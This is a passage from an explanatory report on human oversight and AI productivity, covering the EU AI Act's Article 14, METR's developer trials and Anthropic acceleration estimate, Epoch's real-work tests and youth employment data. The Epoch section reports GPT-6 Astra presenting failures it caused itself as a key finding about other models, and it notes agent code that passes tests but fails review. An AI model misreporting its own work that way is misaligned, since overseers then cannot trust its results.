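The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight, but it regulates AI systems and the organisations that supply and use them. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output. They must also be able to override or ignore the output and stop the system. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias.

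Article 14 covers two main groups of high-risk systems. The first is systems with listed uses, such as choosing job applicants or acting as a safety component in the supply of water or electricity. The Act's duties for these systems apply from December 2, 2027. The second is AI in products that already need outside safety assessment under EU law, such as lifts and some medical devices, where the duties apply from August 2, 2028. The EU postponed both dates in an amendment that took effect in July 2026. The amendment also left AI safety functions in machinery to the EU's separate machinery rules, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly.

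An AI system that decides when a hospital's infusion pump must stop delivering a drug could therefore fall under Article 14. A chatbot that helps an engineer list the pump's hazards probably would not, even though a hazard missing from that list could also injure a patient. Where the article applies, the overseer's powers to override or ignore output cover only output that a person can see. The duty to make abnormal behaviour noticeable could also cover what the system fails to report, but the overseer would need another source of information to discover the omission.

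## METR's studies: how much AI speeds up skilled people

People who must understand a model's output and take responsibility for it can spend as much time on it as the model saved. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has tried since early 2025 to find out how much time AI saves skilled people overall. It has had to change its method, largely because many of the people it studies no longer want to work without AI.

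### Slower with AI in early 2025

METR's first trial ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they already contributed to. They listed the tasks in advance, and METR then randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, both now long out of date. Because METR randomized tasks rather than developers, every developer worked both with and without AI, so a few unusually fast developers could not skew the comparison.

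METR (2025) reports that the tasks took the developers 19% longer on average with AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still estimated that it had saved them 20%.

The evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so AI may have made very little difference. But the 20% saving that developers estimated is far outside that interval, so they were almost certainly wrong about how much AI had helped them.

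### Where the time went

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) uses screen recordings to show how the developers in the trial spent their time. With AI, they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting for the model and reading its output. Checking and correcting AI output took about 9% of their time. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, so they threw away much of the code they checked.

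Nine per cent of 119 minutes is about 11 minutes, more than half of the 19 extra minutes. Even if checking had taken no time, the developers would still have been slightly slower with AI.

Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible explanations and found evidence that five of them contributed to the slowdown. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and knew them well, so they had little to learn from the model. The projects were large and complex, and the model's output was often unreliable. Many requirements for a good change were not written down, such as which old behaviour users depended on. The developers were also too optimistic about AI, which may explain why they kept using it on tasks where it slowed them down.

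Most of these explanations fit the argument in *The Checking Problem* about the effort of checking. An expert who can write a fix in 20 minutes gains little from a draft that takes 15 minutes to check, and loses time if the draft is wrong. A newcomer who would need two hours for the same fix could gain a lot if they could judge the draft.

The developers don't seem to have been too fussy about what they accepted. METR also gave an AI agent a small set of the trial's tasks to do by itself. Its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review. Newer agents do better, but in March 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would still have refused to merge about half of their solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. A team that measured an agent's usefulness by test results alone would have overestimated it.

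The trial covered only sixteen people, all working on code they knew well, so it isn't good evidence about novices or unfamiliar code. It also provides very little evidence about today's tools.

### A second trial, with newer tools

In August 2025, METR started a second trial of the same kind. By then, many open-source developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Ten of the original developers came back and 47 new ones joined, and together they worked on more than 800 tasks. The new developers came from more varied projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR (2026) gives these results:

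| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning developers | Late 2025, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Change in task time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI. An 18% reduction makes a developer about 1.2 times as fast. Both of the late-2025 intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. Combining the two groups, with more weight on the more precise result, gives a reduction of about 6%, which could also be due to chance.

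The new developers appear to have gained less than the returning ones, even though some of them worked on smaller and newer projects. We would expect the opposite if deep familiarity and large codebases had slowed people down in the first trial. But this is weak evidence against those explanations, because with only ten returning developers, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

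The change among returning developers is more striking, because many of the same people went from a measured slowdown to a measured time saving. Better tools are the obvious explanation, and practice probably helped too. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its new data "only very weak evidence" of how much more, because of who took part and which tasks they brought.

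### Why the second trial became unreliable

The first problem was recruitment. Participants had to do about half of their tasks without AI, and a growing share of developers refused to do so, even for $50 an hour on work of their own choosing. One developer from the first trial wanted to help but felt torn, explaining, "I really like using AI!" The trial therefore probably left out the developers who gained most from AI.

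METR lost more information when the developers chose their tasks. Between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand, because they might be randomly assigned to be done by hand.

A few such tasks can account for most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has eight ordinary tasks that take two hours each by hand, and AI cuts that time by 10%. The developer also has two tasks that take 20 hours each by hand and two hours each with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and about 18 with AI, a saving of 67%. If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the trial will find a saving of 10%. Randomization makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that developers submit.

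The comparison was not entirely fair even for the submitted tasks, because some developers were less likely to finish a task without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. If people give up mainly on long tasks, the tasks they complete without AI will tend to be shorter, and working without AI will look faster than it is.

The developers' records of their time also became less reliable. A developer can start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs. If the agent runs for 40 minutes and the developer spends 10 minutes instructing it and checking its work, the task could count as 10 minutes or as 50. Developers told METR that this kind of time was hard to report. The trial could have overstated or understated the time saved, depending on what they wrote down.

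There were smaller problems too. Some developers said that code quality, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed depending on whether they could use AI. Some also chose different kinds of work now that they had agents. METR thinks the selection effects were mainly due to developers' higher expectations of AI, but the pay cut probably contributed.

METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on how much these developers gained. This seems right, but it assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI helps with most. In the first trial, they couldn't tell whether it helped them on average. They may be better at ranking tasks than at estimating time, and the difference between two hours and 20 hours is hard to miss. Still, developers may have withheld some tasks merely because they disliked doing them by hand.

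A larger time saving would also not mean an equally large gain in productivity. Without AI, the developer with the two 20-hour tasks might have skipped them as not worth the effort. AI would then have added two finished tasks of modest value rather than saving 36 hours of work. The same problem affects METR's February 2026 analysis of 5,305 records of its technical staff's Claude Code sessions, because people give agents work they would never have done themselves. METR presents the analysis as a way to find an upper bound on productivity gains.

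### Asking people instead

Surveys avoid the recruitment problem, since nobody has to give up AI to answer one, but they rely on people's impressions of their own speed. METR doubts that such impressions are good enough for important decisions. In its review of a risk report by Anthropic, METR (2026) objected to the company's use of a staff survey as evidence that its model could not automate research. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence.

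In a later survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer a task would take without AI, and value, meaning what the respondent's team or managers would find worthwhile. Someone who uses an agent to build a chart in five minutes instead of two hours gains a lot of speed, but very little value if nobody needed the chart. Separating the two should make the answers more informative, though it can't correct people's mistaken impressions of how long the work would have taken without AI.

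### Two models on the same task

Another way around the recruitment problem is to give everyone AI but vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design, published in November. METR randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants all had the same task, and each had eight hours of active human time to make a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster.

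People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which METR calls a 1.8-fold speed-up.

The design fixes several faults of the second trial. METR supplies the task, so participants can't hold one back, and people who refuse to work without AI have no reason to stay away. Progress is also easy to measure by whether the script runs faster. Counting active human time should help with agents that work while their user does something else, although two people with the same active time may have waited very different lengths for their results.

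But the pilot compares one model with another, so it can't show how much either of them helps compared with no AI. To get that figure, we would have to multiply 1.8 by the speed-up from Opus 4.6 itself:

- If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast at this task as they were without AI, Fable 5 made them 3.6 times as fast.
- If Opus 4.6 made no difference, Fable 5 made them 1.8 times as fast.
- If Opus 4.6 made the work take 19% longer, as the early-2025 tools did in the first trial, Fable 5 made them only 1.5 times as fast.

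The last case is unlikely for a 2026 model on this kind of task, but the pilot's result is compatible with all of them.

The speed-up also doesn't measure what the people contributed. If Fable 5 could have done just as well alone, the 1.8 would mostly measure the difference between two models, and the human hours would have added nothing. To find out, researchers would need to compare these results with runs in which the model works alone with the same time and computing power. That comparison is also the test for synergy, in which the pair does better than either alone.

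Making a script faster also suits a model particularly well, because the goal is a single number, the model can measure its own progress, and mistakes show up quickly. The developers in the first trial, by contrast, had to satisfy unwritten standards in code that other people would maintain for years. A model could be 1.8 times as useful for speeding up a script and hardly more useful for the developers' kind of work. METR published the result as an unpolished research note, which is appropriate for a pilot on one task.

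### Faster progress at Anthropic

A company can also measure the results of research instead of the time it takes. In autumn 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

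METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it.

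METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so a doubling in the pace of research would not mean that AI had doubled it. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate has gone from 1 to 2, AI would be responsible for 0.8 of the increase and the rate without it would be 1.2, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The same calculation gives 1.2 times if the overall rate is 1.3 times the old one, and 2.1 times if the overall rate is 3 times the old one. These figures leave out any help that AI was already giving before October 2025.

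Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed details could help other AI developers move faster, which is plausible. The evidence would not have settled the matter anyway, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR could still state its overall conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. But the public has to trust METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions.

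The estimate matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it if its progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the reason. In the documents for its planned share sale, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, says she thinks Anthropic has already met it. The evidence that METR could publish doesn't settle the question, because the central estimate is so close to 2 and the range is from 1.3 to 3.

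We also learn less about skilled people from the assessment than from the trials. A research team can make faster progress because its members work faster, because agents do work that nobody did before, or because better models make each experiment more useful. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, so people still do some essential work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But the evidence comes mainly from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica is unsure how far it applies to more complex work.

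### Do faster individuals deliver more software?

Anthropic also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a research note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa uses an economic model to estimate what that means for a researcher's overall output. The model divides a researcher's time between coding and everything else. Let *β* be the share of time that went on coding before AI, and *g* the speed-up per hour of coding. A third quantity, *σ*, measures how well extra code can make up for less of the other work. If researchers divide their time as well as possible, their total output rises by a factor of

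*U* = [*β·g*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ* − 1))

When *σ* is close to 1, researchers keep spending the same share of their time on coding, and the formula reduces to *g* to the power *β*. Code output then also rises by a factor of *g*, so *g* is 8. A researcher who used to spend a third of their time coding becomes twice as productive, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Productivity rises by a factor of 1.7 for a researcher who spent a quarter of their time coding, and by a factor of 2.8 for one who spent half. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone plausibly make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

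At the other extreme, *σ* is 0 and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as planning and review. Even if coding became instant, a researcher who used to spend a third of their time on it could then produce only 1.5 times as much. That limit would apply to their code too, so Anthropic's figure of eight times as much code seems to rule this case out.

That reasoning holds only if today's code is as useful per line as the old code. Agents can write long-winded code, and some of it may be for things nobody would have bothered to build by hand. If only half the code is as useful as before, useful output has risen fourfold, and the researcher who spent a third of their time coding is 1.6 times as productive instead of twice. We can't tell from the amount of merged code alone which figure is closer.

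Data from many companies suggest that the gains are very uneven. CircleCI sells a service that builds and tests code automatically, and its *2026 State of Software Delivery* covers millions of these runs. Average daily runs rose by 59% in a year, but the median team's rose by only about 4%. That team's runs increased by about 15% on separate working copies of the code, where developers and agents try out changes, and fell by about 7% on the shared codebase. It was apparently starting more work but merging slightly less. Only about 71% of runs on the shared codebase succeeded, the lowest rate in more than five years.

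These figures are useful because they don't depend on people's impressions of their own speed. But more runs don't necessarily mean more delivered features. An agent may start a new run after every small edit, while a team that groups its changes will merge less often without delivering less. CircleCI also didn't compare similar teams with and without AI, and it has an interest in showing that companies need better testing.

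A team could still write code faster without delivering more. If a change takes one day to write and two days to review and test, halving the writing time shortens the total from three days to two and a half. If the extra changes also lengthen the wait for review, as seems to have happened at Meta, the total may not fall at all.

In its 2024 survey, DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, found that teams that used more AI tended to deliver slightly less software and have less stable releases. In its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, teams that used more AI tended to deliver more software, but still with less stability, meaning more failed releases and unplanned repairs. Teams that adopt AI early may differ from others in many ways, so the surveys can't show that AI caused either difference. They also rely on what people report about their own teams, but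 this is probably less of a problem than in the METR trials, because it is easier to remember a failed release than to estimate how long a task would have taken without AI.

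## Replacing people: tests on real work and employment records

A model can save an engineer's time without replacing the engineer. Replacement raises three separate questions: whether a model can do a task unaided as well as an employee, whether the organisation then uses less human effort, and whether fewer people have jobs.

A model that fails the unaided test can still save effort if a person can check and repair its draft faster than they could write one. Saving effort does not necessarily eliminate jobs. Suppose a feature takes ten hours of engineering and a model cuts that to five. A company that continues to build 100 features a year needs half as many hours. If the lower cost leads it to build 250, it needs 25% more hours than before.

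### Epoch's test on its own work

In February 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, began testing whether models could do its staff's work. Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, gave AI systems some of Ho's own tasks and counted a task as complete only if the result was good enough to use. The systems failed every task. One agent was asked to copy an article from Google Docs to Epoch's newsletter and website, but it moved only part of the text and handled the footnotes badly. Ho estimated a 10% chance that AI could do that whole job by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

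*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six newer models. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, although two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, lead the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round of tests with earlier models. It included 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch scored the output against a rubric of the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

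The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. This can happen even when a model meets most of the requirements, because acceptable work has to meet all of them. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each of them 95% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all 20 only 36% of the time.

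The models may also have scored mainly on the easier requirements. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into usable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the tested models' answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the tested models' abilities. When Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic in its house style, with many examples to follow, the model included too much information, while a human designer produced a simple chart. The models did better at coding and data analysis.

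These errors help explain how a model can lead the index and still fail the work test. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often compare new models with old ones instead of with people, and often cover only tasks that are easy to grade. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, eight points above Fable 5.1. That is good evidence of progress, but the score doesn't show how good a chart has to be before an editor will print it.

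Epoch's test is stricter than most jobs because it requires finished work on the first attempt, without a colleague's comments. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. Dropping tasks that models can do lowers the average score below what it would be for Epoch's work as a whole. METR's second trial had a similar problem because developers held back the tasks on which AI would have helped them most.

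### Research judgement with and without a score

Designing experiments was one of the open-ended tasks on which models fell short at Epoch. But *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that the best model designed experiments better than human experts did.

The test separates choosing experiments from programming them. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single AI chip and reports the results. The model then designs the next experiment. Each attempt can last up to 120 hours and use up to 40 hours of chip time. The eight tasks include selecting training data for a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts, and each task produces a numerical score.

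Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The experts had the same coding agent and the same limits, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

The test measures how much chip time a model needs to match the best expert's score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert on average, so it would need about 17 hours to match a score that took the expert 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage could be very small. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' attempts. Fable 5.1 was 1.7 times as efficient, but its interval includes no advantage. The comparison favours the humans because it sets the average of a model's runs against the best human attempt,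 which makes the Opus 5.5 result impressive. From December 2025, the best models' efficiency doubled about every three months, while their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of chip time, doubled only about every 15 months.

People still designed and built the tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn estimate took 30 hours each, including deciding what to measure. The test also didn't include experts working with a model's help, so it can't show whether they would do better than Opus 5.5 working alone.

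*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on an earlier decision, which research to do. Models read 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and predicted which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The researchers had discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and Baig and colleagues kept only the preferences that researchers said they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would match these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, matched 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%.

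The two studies may disagree because only one has results that are easy to measure. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback, while Baig and colleagues describe evaluating research ideas as hard to verify. Epoch's pilot experiment fits this explanation. The results did not show that GPT-6 Astra's limit was too tight, and a person had to notice. In TasteVal, a conclusion that wrong would probably have led to a poor score, and the model could have tried something else.

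The chance to try another approach may matter as much as having a score. In TASTE, a model makes one judgement before anyone has done the research. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) also had models choose in advance, but then ran the experiments. Six models proposed 415 small experiments based on seven recent papers about language processing, forecast which would succeed and ranked them. Their first choices matched the most valued experiment more often than random picks would. But Kanke could not show that this was better than simply taking the experiment a model had written down first. So choosing well without feedback was still hard, even when results could be measured. The evidence is limited because other models judged which experiments were valuable. A cleaner test would give models the TasteVal tasks but let them run only one experiment.

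TASTE also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. If a model preferred a proposal that would have turned out better than the experts' choice, the test would count that as a mistake.

In engineering, making a slow function faster resembles TasteVal, because a model can time the function, change it and time it again. Deciding whether customers need the function resembles TASTE. On present evidence, an organisation has much better reason to let a model decide how to speed up the function than whether customers need it.

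### Do organisations use less human effort?

There is little direct evidence on whether models reduce the total time people spend on review. Meta and Anthropic now require fewer human approvals for many changes, but neither company reports the total hours people now spend on review. METR found that developers' estimates of their own time savings are unreliable.

Fable 5.1 can now make a basic chart, so Epoch has partly automated that step, which a designer used to do. The charts are acceptable most of the time but not always, so somebody still has to check each one, but checking a chart takes much less time than making it. Epoch is nevertheless growing, and in October it was advertising jobs in several areas, including research and design.

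For the other tasks, whether a model saves effort depends on how long its mistakes take to fix. Hong and colleagues say that a person must still evaluate output that scores 65% and fix each mistake. An editor can quickly delete half the labels on a cluttered chart. A misread experiment takes much longer to fix, because someone has to find the fault in the set-up and run it again. A model with the same score on both tasks could therefore save a lot of effort on the first and add work on the second.

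### What payroll records show

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an August update of a study that first appeared a year earlier. It uses records from ADP, an American payroll company. The main sample contains firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in a given month.

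Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured exposure to AI using ratings made with GPT-4 of how far a language model could automate each task in an occupation. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation and sorted occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. The score describes what a model could do, so it doesn't show whether any particular employer uses one.

They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed group.

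Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110, from a starting level of 100). More than 40% of this gap between the two groups of young workers comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

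Measured the same way, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and has since grown. The 16% in the headline of an earlier version of the study came from a different calculation, which adjusted for what was happening at each firm.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss many more. The declines occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to take over tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people use it to help with their work, especially for experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues based this distinction on Anthropic's classification of what people ask Claude to do, so it reflects the habits of one company's users.

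The 19% figure is not specific to engineers. The study charts software developers separately in an appendix. The gap remains when the study leaves out computer occupations and technology firms, so software companies that overhired and then stopped hiring can't fully explain it.

### Other explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not estimated the effect of AI, but they test several rival explanations. If higher interest rates had caused the gap, we would expect it to have stopped growing some time after rates peaked, but it kept widening into 2026. The gap also persists when they adjust for remote work and for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates.

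The later fall in exposed occupations does not look like a correction for over-hiring during the pandemic, which should have brought them back to where they started. These occupations did follow a different path from the rest around that time, but by November 2022 they had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other occupations, and the later fall took them below it.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar levels of education. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, or AI may have hurt them because it is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from courses and books.

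The sample may also exaggerate the gap, which is smaller in national surveys. It over-represents large firms and AI-exposed occupations. It also includes only firms that existed for the whole period, so it leaves out new companies, where some of the missing young people may have found work.

Studies cited by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, also found less hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so something else probably started the decline, even if AI later added to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite American government records that show a consistent pattern by workers' age and industries' exposure to AI, though those figures are descriptive too.

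Nearly all of this research looks for a correlation between an occupation's exposure to AI and its employment. Brookings, an American think tank, describes the field as "still in the first inning". Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that did not would be more direct, but two things could distort the results. Growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, and firms may stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work later.

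AI probably explains some of the gap in the United States, because the gap keeps growing and varies with how people use AI. How much it explains is unknown.

### Where future reviewers would come from

If AI does reduce junior hiring, it could eventually undermine human review. A reviewer needs enough experience to tell when a model is wrong, and engineers have usually gained that experience, and the unwritten knowledge that comes with it, by doing the kind of routine work that models now do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be automating the easily checked tasks that used to justify hiring beginners, while making experienced staff more productive.

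Evidence supports some parts of this argument. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people tended to improve on the AI's results if they were better than it at the task and to degrade them if they were worse. The payroll data show lower employment among young people in occupations exposed to AI, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues call an early suggestion that AI may be affecting the career ladder.

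No study here follows a group of young workers long enough to show whether a fall in the number of beginners will lead to a shortage of reviewers, so that prediction is conjecture. A simple calculation suggests that a shortage would take a long time to appear. Assume that people work for 40 years, that it takes ten to become a good reviewer, and that the number of beginners each year falls by 11% and stays at that level. For the first ten years, the supply of experienced reviewers doesn't change. After 20 years, ten of the 30 yearly intakes with enough experience are smaller than before, so there are about 4% fewer reviewers. If the intake fell by half instead, there would be about 17% fewer after 20 years.

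Over the next 20 years, models may become better reviewers than people for most changes, which would make the smaller supply matter less. Companies may also hire more people in their thirties from other fields, or beginners may learn faster with a model to explain the code. But the calculation is based only on the number of people, not on what they learn. A junior engineer who spends three years accepting an agent's changes may know less about the system than one who spent three years writing them. In that case, skilled engineers would be in short supply well before the total number of engineers fell short.

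Companies also have a weak incentive to prevent it. Training a beginner takes senior engineers' time, and the beginner may then leave for a competitor. Each company would rather hire experienced engineers trained elsewhere, which works only while enough other companies keep training beginners.

One modest remedy is to keep sending some low-risk changes to junior engineers, even when software could approve them. The faults caught would not by themselves justify the time spent on these reviews, but juniors would learn how the system fits together. They would learn little about spotting bad changes, because at an error rate like the one Meta reports, a junior could review changes for years without seeing one that causes an incident. To teach that skill, the company would have to plant some faults for them to find.
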